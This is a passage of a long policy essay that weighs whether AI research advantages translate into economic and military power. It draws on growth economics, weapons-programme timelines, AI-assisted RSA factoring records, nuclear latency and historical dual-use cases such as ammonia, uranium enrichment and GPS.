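Benjamin Jones and Lawrence Summers (2022) make a stronger claim for research in *A Calculation of the Social Returns to Innovation*, estimating that each dollar spent on it returns about $13. They imagine a country that stops all innovation for a year and then resumes where it left off. It stays a year behind, and so about 1.8 per cent poorer than it would have been. If people discount the future at 5 per cent a year, the loss is worth 0.018/0.05, or 36 per cent of a year's output. Dividing that by a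 year's research spending, about 2.7 per cent of output, gives the $13 return. The return is still $4 to $5 after counting the cost of the new machines that put the research to use.

These are average returns, and the next dollar may earn less. The calculation also assumes that income per person would stop growing without innovation, which is much of what Erdil and Barnett dispute. But research can earn a high return on each dollar and still account for a modest share of total growth, because research budgets are small. The same point applies to AI workers, as the first row of the table shows.

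Economic output is also a poor measure of some research's value. A cure for a common cancer would give people years of life that barely appear in the national accounts, so the AI executives who talk about curing disease may be partly right about what is most valuable. But premise 2 is about a country's advantage over its rivals, which a cure would increase only indirectly.

Research and automation may not be separate sources of growth. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) estimate that if American businesses had automated no further tasks after 1950, essentially all TFP growth up to 2023 would have disappeared, even with existing machines continuing to improve. In their account, automation helps because it moves tasks from people, who improve slowly, to machines, which improve quickly. Growth therefore required both inventing the machines and installing them. The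 same is true of an AI agent that processes claims, which is a product of AI research. Their numbers are preliminary and rely on ChatGPT estimates of how many tasks each industry had automated.

### A vast increase in research

Research could contribute much more to growth in the future than it did in the past, when research effort grew slowly. In Jones's accounts, research effort rose by about 3 per cent a year, which at an elasticity of a third produced the 1 percentage point of annual growth that he credits to ideas. If AI made research effort grow by 30 per cent a year for long enough, the same formula would give 10 points. But labour could also grow quickly, and at an elasticity of 0.6, labour growth of 30 per cent a year would add 18 points.

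Research in one field, unlike ordinary work, can also produce discoveries that make research in other fields more productive. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, model this feedback loop alongside another, in which higher output pays for more research. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, automating all software research and 5 per cent of the work in other sectors makes growth accelerate without limit within six years.

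Jones and Tonetti forecast much slower growth, although they also let machines gradually take over the production of both goods and ideas. Growth accelerates in their model, but output is only 4 per cent higher by 2040, and 19 per cent higher by 2060, than it would have been without the acceleration. The tasks that people still do slow everything else, much as the number of experiments limited the battery laboratory. The forecasts differ largely because Jones and Tonetti base theirs on the automation of the past seventy years, whereas Davidson and colleagues use recent trends in AI and find that bottlenecks do not prevent the explosion if automation spreads quickly enough. The disagreement is therefore mainly about whether AI will take over tasks as quickly as it has improved, or at a pace closer to that of tractors and computers.

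Research may not be able to absorb an enormous AI workforce. A factory owner who doubles every input can make and sell at least twice as much, but a second research team that repeats the first team's discovery adds almost no value. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, argues that extra researchers help only as far as someone can divide the work into different useful parts and combine the results. He gives the example that no number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because each improvement needs testing before the next can build on it.

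Past returns to research are weak evidence about this limit, because until now there have usually been more ways to divide the work than researchers to do it. Trammell still expects automated research to speed up innovation greatly, and he thinks AI researchers may be much easier to coordinate than people. But if he is right about the limit, the table's last row overstates the value of research, which is already lower there than the value of broad automation.

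*Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023), a review of economic models, finds a similar difference. If machines could do all the work of production, growth would speed up dramatically in almost every model, because machines could then build more machines. If machines could do only research, growth might or might not speed up. But automating all production would require robots that can do physical work as well as people, and inventing those robots is a research problem.

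### Which work AI takes over first

Research would still matter most for a time if AI automated it first, but Erdil and Barnett expect AI to replace a large part of the general workforce before it can fully take over research. They argue that researchers, like the medical scientist in the example, have to handle equipment, coordinate with colleagues and see complicated projects through, and that an AI system that could do all of that could do most other jobs as well. They expect science to speed up greatly only after AI has replaced much of the workforce.

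AI research in particular could be among the first kinds of work that AI automates. Its staff are highly paid, so AI workers can be worth using even if they are expensive to run. A failed experiment does little harm, and one good idea can make up for many bad ones. Few laws require a human to do the work, and the companies that build AI know this job better than any other.

In 2026, research sped up first in fields that need only a computer, notably mathematics and AI research. Erdil and Barnett had pointed out that decades of better programming tools had not dramatically accelerated science. METR's estimate that the pace of research at Anthropic had doubled is a counterexample, though it covers only one company in one field.

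The general workforce has seen no comparable change, and most people still do the jobs they did before. The productivity figures, which run only to the end of 2025, show no jump either. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, TFP growth fell from 1.5 per cent in 2024 to 0.8 per cent in 2025, about its long-run average. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?*, written in early 2025, predicted that AI would soon add 3 to 9 per cent a year to growth, probably towards the lower end. It also gave a precedent for why the gains could take time. The first commercial power station opened in 1882, but electricity did not overtake steam as the main source of power in American industry until about 1920. An insurer has to rebuild its procedures before it can benefit from a new model, while an AI company can use one in its own research straight away.

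Erdil and Barnett's prediction concerns the full automation of research. People still direct most research, so the progress made in 2026 does not refute it. That progress depended more on the type of task than on the occupation. AI writes code for both research laboratories and ordinary software firms, and it does little of the physical work in either laboratories or warehouses. Software and mathematics could well be automated years before most office jobs, and medicine and materials science later than many of them.

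### Two routes to advantage

Research is therefore likely to be a country's best use of AI while capable AI workers are scarce, but broad automation is likely to produce more wealth once they are plentiful. Chip research may be an exception because it has been so productive. Broad automation also has an advantage in rivalry between states, because a rival can learn from a published discovery but does not get the output of another country's automated factories. Jones warns against explaining a single country's growth by its own research, since nearly every country eventually benefits from ideas that arise elsewhere.

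If military advantage comes mainly from research, economic and military advantage have partly different sources, and their fusion is weaker than premise 3 requires. A country could grow rich by using AI throughout its economy, perhaps with models bought from abroad, without leading in the science behind new weapons. A government could also restrict the use of AI in weapons-related research without restricting its use by insurers.

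American research budgets offer some evidence that the routes from research to economic power and to military power can diverge. ITIF (2023), a think tank on technology policy, summarises Fieldhouse and Mertens' finding that when Congress gave more money to non-defence research, business productivity did not change significantly for seven years but was about 0.2 per cent higher after fifteen. More money for defence research produced no such long-run increase. One explanation, reported by ITIF (2024), is that the public often has to wait for defence innovations. That explanation concerns secrecy and what the money paid for, and the same scientists and instruments might have served either purpose.

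The separation is also incomplete because both routes depend on the same models and chips. The same copies of a model could process claims and design experiments on the same day. Research also requires laboratories and skilled researchers, while gains across the wider economy require thousands of firms to reorganise their work. A state could guard its laboratories without much harm to the wider economy. But if it withheld its best models from ordinary firms to keep them from rivals, it would give up much of the economic gain it was trying to protect.

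## How research becomes military power, and what delays it

Another part of Premise 2 is that AI makes a country stronger in war mainly through research. Whether this is true depends on how much work remains after the research is done, and some military capabilities need far more of that later work than others.

### From a finding to a fielded force

Most new weapons go through seven stages. Researchers make a finding, engineers turn it into a design and then a prototype, and testers check whether the prototype works. Factories then mass-produce the weapon, and the armed forces field it, which means giving it to units along with spare parts and people who can repair it. Finally, soldiers train with it and commanders write doctrine, the official guidance on how to fight. The stages overlap, and engineers return to the design when a test fails.

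AI has shortened the early stages most. *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025), a paper from the nuclear-weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, compares three AI results with earlier trends. At the pace of 1994 to 2016, programs that predict the shapes of proteins would not have matched Google DeepMind's AlphaFold until the 2070s. An AI weather model runs 45,000 times as fast as conventional simulations, a gain that better hardware alone would not have brought until 2045. Researchers had been finding about 2,500 new stable inorganic compounds a year, so they would have needed 160 years to find the nearly 400,000 that AI identified.

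These results matter to armed forces because weapons designers rely on similar simulations, and armour and stealth depend on new materials. But all three results are computer predictions, and most of the compounds are probably useless as armour.

The later stages are much slower. Shipbuilders began the first *Columbia*-class submarine in 2020 and plan to finish it in 2031, and even modest changes to a nuclear warhead typically take a decade. Generous and colleagues write that defence planning has relied on two timelines, one for weapons programmes and one for science, which used to match. AI shortens the scientific timeline.

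The political scientist James Fearon discusses these later stages in his chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025). He imagines that AI has a brilliant idea for making swarms of drones work. Someone must still build the factories and settle many small questions about production, and the armed forces must settle many more before they can use the drones in battle. The people making these decisions have conflicting interests and private information. An air force, for example, would still defend its budget even if an AI system produced a better plan.

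### A ten-year programme

Suppose a weapons programme takes ten years and spends 30 per cent of that time on research and design. If AI made research and design instant, the programme would still take seven years. In general, if a stage takes t years today and AI makes it s times as fast, it will take t/s years, and

total time = t₁/s₁ + t₂/s₂ + … + tₙ/sₙ

The total time therefore can't be shorter than the stages that AI doesn't speed up, a limit that computer scientists call Amdahl's law. For illustration, the table divides the other seven years into two years for testing, three for production, and two for fielding and training.

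| What AI speeds up | Research and design | Testing | Production | Fielding and training | Total years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 10 |
| Research and design, ten times as fast | 0.3 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 7.3 |
| Research and design, instant | 0 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 7 |
| The same, with testing twice as fast | 0 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| The same, with production three times as fast | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
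| Everything instant except fielding and training | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

Once research is ten times as fast, making it instant saves less than four more months. A country with research ten times as fast and factories three times as fast would finish in 5.3 years, well ahead of a rival with instant research and ordinary factories.

Simulation could shorten testing by letting engineers reject bad designs before they build anything. Proving that a good design is reliable is harder. Andrea and Mauro Gilli, who study military technology, point out in The Diplomat's *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019) that a 0.1 per cent chance of engine failure is too high for a fighter with only one engine. To be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below 0.1 per cent, engineers need about 3,000 trials in a row without a failure, because 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. A computer might run that many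 in an afternoon, but the trials count only if the simulation reproduces the rare faults that worry the engineers. They need data from real engines to check that it does.

Robots could speed up production, but they would have to be built first. Production can also rise very quickly without them. Britain had 154 military aeroplanes in August 1914 and was building 30,000 a year four years later (Ding and Dafoe, 2021, *Engines of Power*). A ten-year peacetime programme therefore probably includes a good deal of delay that a frightened government could remove without AI.

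The table shows the delay in a single programme, but a country can run several at once. If it starts one every year, then after the first seven years it will get a new weapon every year, each with a seven-year-old design. That delay is tolerable when science moves slowly, but if AI makes science move ten times as fast, each weapon will arrive out of date by 70 years of progress at the old rate. Faster research therefore favours weapons that engineers can improve after delivery, for example by replacing the software.

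### Where the finding is nearly the capability

Codebreaking skips most of the later stages. RSA, a widely used encryption method, relies on a public number that is the product of two secret primes. Anyone who can factor the number into those primes can read the messages it protects. Cryptographers measure progress in factoring with a set of published challenge numbers, and the record set in 2020 was 829 bits (about 250 digits).

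AI agents helped factor two RSA numbers in September 2026. On 3 September, Eric Lu of the AI company Cognition announced that he had factored an 862-bit number using the company's Devin agent (Cook, *New RSA number factored*, 2026). Sixteen days later, Stephen Weis of Anthropic factored an 896-bit number with Claude. *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026) gives both primes, so anyone can check the result by multiplying them.

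The agents adapted existing software to run on graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that also run AI models, and used machines that would otherwise have stood idle. Weis's record took ten days and about 30 GPU-years, according to Eisele (2026), in *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?*, which works out at about 1,100 GPUs running at once. For the best published method, the work needed to factor a number N grows roughly in proportion to

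exp(1.923 × (ln N)^(1/3) × (ln ln N)^(2/3))

By this formula, the 896-bit number took about seven times as much work as the 829-bit one. A 1,024-bit key, which some old systems still use, would take 30 times as much work as the 896-bit number, or about 900 GPU-years. A company with 10,000 suitable GPUs could do that in about a month. But the common 2,048-bit keys would take some 35 billion times as much work as the 896-bit number, or about a trillion GPU-years. Ivezic notes in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026) that ordinary computers still cannot break them.

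No one had to build a factory or train troops to set these records, but they gave little military advantage because armed forces can use longer keys. A better method of attack could invalidate the estimates of how hard those longer keys are to break.

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics underlying some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies told the US government, withheld their methods, and moved up the replacement of their own encryption from several years away to the first half of 2027. Three days earlier, the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks and makes codes for the US government, had urged the operators of national security systems to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, which is meant to resist quantum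 computers. Officials said there was no immediate threat, according to *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026). The companies say the new standards do not share the weaknesses, but they have not said which systems are weak or how much an attack would cost, so outsiders cannot tell how close the finding is to a usable capability.

If research finds a way to break a form of encryption, most of the slow work falls on the defender. An attacker may need only the method and enough chips, while the defender has to replace software and equipment wherever that encryption is used. Even a complete replacement would not protect messages that a rival had already intercepted and stored.

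Some findings in cryptography are a long way from any use. In November 2026 Anthropic gave cryptographers a new quantum algorithm for attacking certain lattice problems, the mathematical basis of several post-quantum standards. The Cryptography Incident Review Group concluded in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that breaking the current standards with the algorithm would take vastly more computation than the best earlier attacks, which were already far from practical. The algorithm also needs a large quantum computer. The finding does change the estimate of how quickly security grows as the systems are scaled up. The group expects improvements to the attack soon, but does not know whether they will threaten the standards in practice.

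Failed attempts are cheap in factoring research, as in the rest of mathematics. Generous and colleagues estimate that half a dozen mathematicians might spend a year and a million dollars on one long-shot idea. They think AI agents could generate and test a thousand ideas in a few minutes for a few hundred dollars.

Breaking an enemy's code can give a country a large advantage in war. Ding and Dafoe quote an assessment that radio intelligence was the most important single factor in defeating German submarines in the First World War. The British still needed stations to intercept the signals and ships to act on them, but they could use the navy they already had.

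Cyber operations are similar, with a few more steps. A model that finds a flaw in an enemy's software may also be able to write a program to exploit it. The attacker must then get into the right network and stay hidden until the attack, and the defender may repair the flaw in the meantime. Fearon expects AI to help with those repairs too. He also thinks disabling a rival's nuclear command systems would disarm the rival only temporarily, so the attacker would have to follow up with a physical attack or overthrow the rival's government.

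### Drones, missiles and ships

For physical weapons, more of the delay comes from manufacturing and testing. Drones are an intermediate case because engineers can update the software on drones already in the field, but an army that loses thousands of them needs thousands more, and people who know how to use them. Fearon credits early use of drones with helping Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh and helping Ukraine hold back Russian advances. Missiles need flight tests and dedicated production lines, and a submarine may spend a decade in the shipyard.

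The table ranks these capabilities by how much of the delay faster research could remove. Nobody has measured this, so the ranking is a judgement based on the cases above.

| Capability | Main work after the finding | How far research is the constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Codebreaking | Computing, intercepting messages | Almost entirely |
| Cyber operations | Getting into networks and staying hidden | Mostly |
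| Drones | Mass production, training | Mostly for software, much less for numbers |
| Missiles | Flight tests, production | Mainly in the early stages |
| Ships and submarines | Construction, training crews | Very little |

The military half of premise 2 is therefore fairly convincing for codes and computer networks. For most physical weapons, a country could gain more from AI that runs factories than from AI that runs laboratories. Fearon suggests that the most important military gains may go to whichever country uses AI to make its arms industry radically more efficient, and he thinks achieving this will depend more on politics and organisation than on the AI.

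Electricity made mass production possible once it had overtaken steam in American factories, according to Ding and Dafoe. Few of the engineers who electrified the factories were doing military research, but American industry went on to build more than 250,000 aircraft in the Second World War, more than Britain and Germany combined.

### The case for a decisive lead

Aschenbrenner's main historical evidence that a technological lead can be decisive is the Gulf War of 1991, in which an American-led coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, and the coalition barely matched it in troops, tanks and artillery. The ground war lasted 100 hours. According to *Situational Awareness*, 292 coalition soldiers died, compared with 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqis, and the coalition lost 31 tanks while destroying more than 3,000. Aschenbrenner attributes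 this to a lead of 20 to 30 years in technologies such as sensors, guided munitions and early stealth. He argues that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive.

The Gulf War is good evidence that a lead in fielded equipment can decide a war. It is much weaker evidence about a lead in research, because the coalition had already built its equipment and trained with it. A better tank design that had not yet been built would not have helped either side in 1991. The casualty figures also reflect the coalition troops' much better training and the more than five weeks of bombing before their ground attack, not just technology.

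To turn a two-year lead in AI into a 20-year lead in equipment, a country would have to make the whole path from research finding to fielded force about ten times as fast. In the ten-year programme, instant research makes the path only 1.4 times as fast. If testing and production were instant too, the two years of fielding and training would still limit the gain to five times. Aschenbrenner would reply that robot factories can build the weapons and robot armies need little training. His conclusion may follow if AI automates physical work as well as research, but faster research alone would not produce a 20-year lead.

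The two dangers that Mitre described to the Senate also differ in how much has to happen after the research. A "wonder weapon", such as a decisive cyberattack, needs little beyond the research result itself. Mitre asked the senators what the government would do if a company announced a model equivalent to a million programmers, each as good as the top 1 per cent of humans. A "systemic shift" depends on armed forces adopting AI, which might also change whether they do better with a few precise weapons or many cheaper ones, or with central or dispersed command.

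Aschenbrenner thinks that a lead of a couple of years could be decisive even against a nuclear power, because better sensors could find its submarines and mobile launchers, and missile defences could stop whatever survived. Fearon disagrees, because an attacker would have to destroy nearly all of the defender's nuclear weapons at once, in an operation with thousands of steps that nobody can rehearse. The defender could also add decoys, move its weapons at random or find other ways to deliver them. Fearon points to North Korea, whose economy is tiny compared with America's but whose nuclear weapons make it very dangerous to invade.

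Fearon argues that no leader could be sure enough of success to make an attack worth the risk, even though the attack might succeed. If he is right, an advantage like the coalition's would be worth much less against China or Russia than it was against Iraq. It could still matter in a war over territory that neither side values enough to risk a nuclear exchange.

### Why armed forces adopt slowly

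The political scientist Michael Horowitz argued in 2010 that the spread of a military innovation depends on how much money and organisational change it requires. An armed force may have to create new units, retrain its officers or abolish jobs that powerful people hold. These requirements can delay the adoption of even a technology that already works.

Military organizations can be slow to adopt a technology that threatens their officers' independence. The US Navy had the opportunity to use radio in 1899 but took about 15 years to integrate it fully, according to Ding and Dafoe. Captains had been their own masters at sea, and senior officers feared that radio would let people on land give them orders, a problem that better radios would not have solved.

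Other forces were also slow. Heinrich Hertz demonstrated radio waves in 1888, the British fleet had radio in 1900, and navies first used it in war in 1904. Germany did not equip its whole air force with radio until 1938. People at the time also did not foresee what electricity would do. Popular writers expected death rays, but most of the progress was in communications. Bradley Fiske, an American naval officer and inventor, did as much as anyone to electrify the navy, yet he wrote in 1904 that radio had "no military usefulness whatever".

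If AI followed the same timetable, starting from the deep learning breakthroughs of the early 2010s, its largest military effects might not come until around the 2050s. Ding and Dafoe offer this as a rough guide based on a single case, and they acknowledge evidence that new technologies now raise productivity sooner than they used to. They wrote in 2021, before AI agents could do much research. An armed force can copy a model onto its existing computers far more quickly than it could rewire a fleet, although its officers may resist the change just as strongly.

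Ding and Dafoe's timetable may also be wrong for the products of automated research. It describes how a general-purpose technology, one with uses almost everywhere, gradually changes a whole armed force. AI is such a technology, but many of the things it helps invent will be narrower, and narrow inventions can spread faster. The US Navy introduced the first modern submarine in 1900, and by 1913 all the leading navies had substantial fleets of them. Thirteen years was quick for a new kind of warship, but it is several times longer than the lead Aschenbrenner considers decisive.

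Ding and Dafoe compare Russia's submarines with its army's communications to explain why some countries gained more from electricity than others. Before the First World War, Russia's submarines were nearly as good as Britain's, but its army had few telephones and little skill in encrypting radio messages. The Germans could therefore read the army's marching orders at the Battle of Tannenberg in 1914, where they captured about 100,000 men. The Russian military had tried hard to electrify, training scientists and sponsoring research, but the country had no leading electrical firms and too few skilled workers. Ding and Dafoe conclude that a wide base of engineers will matter more for AI than star researchers. This counts against premise 2, because a country could have the best laboratories and still lack the engineers to adapt their results to thousands of military uses.

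### Why advanced weapons are hard to copy

A rival that steals a finding still has to get through the same stages. Gilli and Gilli argue in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2019) that weapons have become too complex for latecomers to close a military gap cheaply by imitating the leader, as scholars had generally assumed they could. Imperial Germany built a battleship comparable to Britain's *Dreadnought*, but a century later China was struggling to produce jet fighters to rival America's. China lagged in stealth, engines and aerospace software, all of which a modern fighter needs.

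Much of the necessary knowledge is also tacit, meaning that engineers learn it through practice and cannot fully explain it. In War on the Rocks, Gilli and Gilli quote former US defence secretary Ashton Carter and his co-authors, who wrote that knowledge is hard to steal if it cannot be written down.

Their argument implies that a leader is protected from imitators, but automated research could weaken that protection. When an AI system does the engineering, much more of the work exists as text, code and experimental records, which spies can copy. Some of the skill is in the model's weights, so a thief who took them would get part of that skill as well as the results. A rival with good AI and good laboratories might also rediscover what it could not steal, but it would still need the people and machines to make a reliable engine.

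Complexity slows the leader too. Suppose one country makes a finding and a rival obtains it two years later. If each needs seven years to turn it into a fielded weapon, the leader fields it in year seven and the rival in year nine, so the two-year lead in research becomes a two-year lead in deployment. If the rival's factories and armed forces need only four years, it will have the weapon in year six, a year before the leader.

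## Whether military and economic advantage can still be told apart

Much of the work that makes a country rich or strong is not research, and a state can usually keep the economic and military parts of that work separate. Banking and artillery training, for example, do not depend on each other. Premise 3 concerns research itself. If it is true, a state that builds the capacity to invent new industries also has the capacity to invent new weapons, even if it does not want it.

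### Four connections between wealth and arms

People who call economic and military power inseparable may have any of four connections in mind.

1. *Wealth pays for arms.* A country that grows rich from tourism can tax its hotels and buy fighter jets abroad. The hotels and the air force share nothing but money.
2. *One product has two uses.* This is ordinary dual use. A lorry can carry vegetables or ammunition, and some factories can supply both markets with the same machines.
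3. *Findings pass from one side to the other.* Spin-off is the passage of a military finding into civilian industry, as happened with the jet engine. Spin-on is the reverse, as when armies adopted graphics chips that engineers had developed for video games.
4. *One research capacity produces both kinds of finding.* The same models, chips, laboratories and people can work on a battery this month and on armour the next.

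Only the last is fusion in the strict sense. The distinction matters because each connection gives a government a different place to intervene.

| Connection | What the two sides share | Where a government could separate them |
|---|---|---|
| Wealth pays for arms | Money | Military budgets and arms sales |
| One product has two uses | A product or a factory | Sales of the product, inspection of the factory |
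| Spin-off and spin-on | A finding | Publication, patents and licences |
| Fusion | The means of research | Access to those means, or the tasks that people give them |

### Ammonia, uranium and satellite navigation

Synthetic ammonia helps to feed much of the world, and it also kept the German army supplied with explosives in the First World War. The chemist Fritz Haber showed in 1909 how to combine nitrogen from the air with hydrogen, and the company BASF opened the first factory in 1913. A second process turns the ammonia into nitric acid:

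N₂ + 3H₂ → 2NH₃

NH₃ + 2O₂ → HNO₃ + H₂O

Nitric acid is an ingredient of TNT. Combined with more ammonia, it gives ammonium nitrate, which is both a fertiliser and an explosive. Germany had imported most of its nitrates from Chile and turned to its ammonia industry when the British blockade cut off the supply.

This is a very strong case of dual use, but the factory could make only nitrogen compounds, so it did not help anyone design a better submarine. Haber's own research institute in Berlin is a better example of fusion. When war came, he and his colleagues switched to developing poison gas, using their skills from peacetime chemistry.

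Uranium enrichment is also dual-use. Natural uranium contains 0.7 per cent uranium-235, most power stations use fuel with 3 to 5 per cent, and a bomb typically needs about 90 per cent. The same centrifuges can produce all of these. Most of the effort, which physicists measure in units of separative work, comes early. If a plant discards waste containing 0.3 per cent uranium-235, it has done about three-quarters of the work for weapons-grade uranium by the time it reaches 4.5 per cent, and about 98 per cent of the work by the time it reaches 60 per cent. A state with a large fuel industry is therefore close to having bomb material. But inspectors can weigh the uranium and measure its enrichment, so they can still tell fuel from weapons material.

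The American satellite navigation system, GPS, is an example of both dual use and spin-off. The Department of Defense built it for the armed forces, and the same satellites now guide taxis and missiles. For years the government kept an accurate encrypted signal for its own forces and deliberately degraded the signal for everyone else. During the Gulf War, the army was short of military receivers and used civilian ones, so the government switched the degradation off. It ended the practice permanently in 2000. The technical barrier worked, but the government kept it only while it found it useful.

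A general AI research system can be used to develop many different products. Much of the difference between the Genesis Mission's battery and nuclear-weapons projects lies in the instructions and data the AI is given. In their chapter of the RAND collection by Kreps and colleagues, the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe point out that somebody could use a drug-discovery model to engineer a pathogen without changing anything visible at the laboratory.

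Human research communities have always served both economic and military purposes to some extent, as Haber's institute did. But it takes years to retrain a biologist as a missile engineer, whereas a single general model has already been trained in both subjects to some degree. AI makes the switch faster and extends it to more fields.

### A country with no weapons programme

Suppose country A leads the world in AI research but has no weapons programme, and its rival, country B, has a conventional arms industry. Should B count A as armed?

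Nuclear scholars have long studied a similar question about countries that could build a bomb but have not. They call this nuclear latency, or latent capability. In 1977 a Yugoslav general, Ivan Kukoč, announced that his country had "a powerful industrial–technological research capacity" that could basically meet its military needs. He warned that Yugoslavia would arm itself with nuclear weapons if anyone attacked it. The political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann (2024), in *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence*, uses this case to introduce three ways in which an unarmed country might deter an attack:

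- It can threaten to build a bomb, which its rivals would dislike even if it never used one.
- It can threaten to build a bomb during the war and then use it. Japan could do this without saying anything, since American intelligence estimated in 1999 that it could have a crude weapon within a year.
- It can leave its rivals unsure whether it already has one. In 1991 the commander of the coalition against Iraq, Norman Schwarzkopf, feared that Iraq might use a nuclear device against his troops, although it had none.

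Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), thought that the ability to build a nuclear weapon, known as latency, was the best deterrent. "You don't need to develop a weapon, you just develop that capability," he said in 2004, according to War on the Rocks. Many scholars disagree. Rupal Mehta and Rachel Whitlark, whom Fuhrmann quotes, concluded that "latency by itself provides few security benefits". A main difficulty is the time needed to build a bomb. Germany and the Soviet Union conquered Poland in little more than a month in 1939, and no country without nuclear weapons could build one that quickly today. An attacker might also destroy the necessary factories first.

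Delay matters for country A as well. Imagine that its AI does the work of a million researchers, while B has 100,000, a fifth of them working on weapons. A could match B's weapons research by reassigning 2 per cent of its capacity, and exceed all of B's research, civilian and military, by reassigning a little over 10 per cent. It could do this in an afternoon. But it would then have findings, and B needs to worry about weapons. In any given field, A is as good as armed if

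time for A to switch + time for A to build < time for B to notice + time for B to respond

In cyber operations, A might need only a few weeks to develop a weapon, and B might notice nothing until the attack. The AI-assisted records for factoring RSA numbers, for example, involved no factory that a spy satellite could have photographed. Missiles and submarines would still take A years to test and build, and B could see much of that work. B should therefore treat A as nearly armed for cyber operations but not yet for war at sea.

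A would find it harder than Japan does to reassure its rival. Latent deterrence requires both sensitive technology and visible restraint, according to SMA's *Influence Without Arms* (2025), a summary of a talk Fuhrmann gave to a US defence research programme. Restraint matters because a threat to arm in response to an attack works only if the rival believes it will be safe as long as it does not attack. Japan shows restraint by letting the IAEA inspect its nuclear plants. If A opened its data centres, inspectors would see chips running but could not tell from them whether the work concerned vaccines or malware.

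Uncertainty might make B more cautious, or it might give B a reason to attack while it still can. In *Influence Without Arms*, the book that contains his chapter, Fuhrmann finds both effects in the nuclear record. Nuclear latency strengthens deterrence and increases a country's influence, but it also sets off conflicts and arms races.

Iran shows how badly this can go. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear facilities, destroying or badly damaging all but one of its declared enrichment plants. By November 2026 Iran had still not let inspectors return to the bombed sites, and the IAEA was "increasingly concerned" about the remaining plant, which it had never inspected (Reuters, *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says*, 2026). Iran told the agency that talks on monitoring could not proceed while it faced military threats (Associated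 Press, *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed while it is under threat*, 2026). It has raised the prospect of enriching uranium to 90 per cent (Stephen N R, *Has Iran moved closer to a nuclear bomb while inspectors are kept out?*). The attack destroyed much of Iran's capability but also ended much of the inspection that could have shown what Iran was doing with the rest. Iran is an imperfect model for country A, though, because its enemies already suspected it of wanting a bomb.

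Another weakness of the nuclear analogy is that latency is harder to define for AI. Ford (2024), in *Nuclear "Latency" and its Discontents*, accepts that latency is real but calls it a "slippery" concept even for nuclear weapons. A country with enrichment plants is a known number of steps from one particular weapon, whereas a country with excellent research AI is an unknown number of steps from many weapons, including some that nobody has thought of. Counting a country as armed on that basis would mean counting every advanced economy as armed.

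A rival will act on what it believes, even if the belief is wrong. Karl Mueller, another contributor to Kreps and colleagues' collection, therefore advises a country that leads in AI not to exaggerate the technology's military potential. He doubts that the US government could follow this advice even if it tried, because AI companies have more influence on public expectations and need exciting forecasts to attract investors.

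### What military research left behind

Military research can have lasting effects on civilian industry. During the Second World War, the US Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD) funded a huge programme of applied research, which produced medical treatments as well as weapons. Gross and Sampat (2023), in *America, Jump-Started*, used data on every invention the office funded to trace its effects on different parts of the country. They found that the wartime work gave rise to clusters of technology companies, with more high-tech start-ups and more jobs, and that these effects lasted until at least the 1970s, about a quarter of a century after OSRD closed.

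This looks like more than spin-off, because the gains stayed local, whereas firms anywhere could have used a published finding. Gross and Sampat attribute the gains to companies and skilled people attracting others to the same place. Civilian industry went on using research capacity that the war had created, which is some evidence for premise 3, though only in one direction, from war to peace.

The study has limits as a guide to AI. OSRD needed results quickly and had good reason to choose strong laboratories, so some of the places it favoured might have prospered anyway. Gross and Sampat themselves caution against generalising from the war to other settings in a separate paper, *The World War II Crisis Innovation Model*. Wartime research capacity was also mostly people and laboratories that were hard to move. A company can copy an AI model to another city in minutes, although its engineers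 and chips still tend to cluster.

*The Intellectual Spoils of War?* (Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen, 2019) provides evidence from ordinary defence budgets. It covers 26 industries across the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, over 23 years, and French firms from 1980 to 2015. A simple comparison would mislead because governments may fund industries that are already growing, so the study predicts each industry's defence funding from changes in the national budget and the industry's usual share of it. A terrorist attack, for example, raises research funding for aerospace far more than for textiles, for reasons that have little to do with how well either industry is doing.

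"The Intellectual Spoils of War?" found that when government-funded research in an industry rises by 10 per cent, firms increase their own research spending by 5 to 6 per cent. In American aerospace, about $3.0 billion of defence research in 2002 led to another $1.9 billion of private research. The paper estimates that private research spending across the United States was $85 billion higher than it would have been without defence research.

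The effect on productivity was much smaller. American defence research grew by a third between 2001 and 2004, after the attacks of 11 September, but this raised annual TFP growth by only 0.005 percentage points. Fieldhouse and Mertens similarly found no long-run gain in business productivity from defence research. Military research can thus greatly benefit civilian laboratories without adding much to the economy.

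Moretti and colleagues give three possible reasons why firms spend more. The government may pay for laboratories and training that also serve civilian projects, which would be fusion. Findings may spread to other firms in the industry, which would be spin-off. The money may also help firms that have trouble borrowing. The 5 to 6 per cent combines all three, so it cannot show how much is due to fusion.

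They also found that the benefits cross borders. When the United States spends more on defence research in chemicals, German chemical companies increase their research too. Spin-off can therefore make a country richer without giving it much of an advantage over its rivals.

Neither study tests whether a state with a large civilian research capacity can turn it to military use quickly, which is the question that would matter most for AI. Both cover government spending that benefited civilian industry, whereas in AI private companies pay for most of the research and armed forces adopt the results.

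### Why a separation may survive

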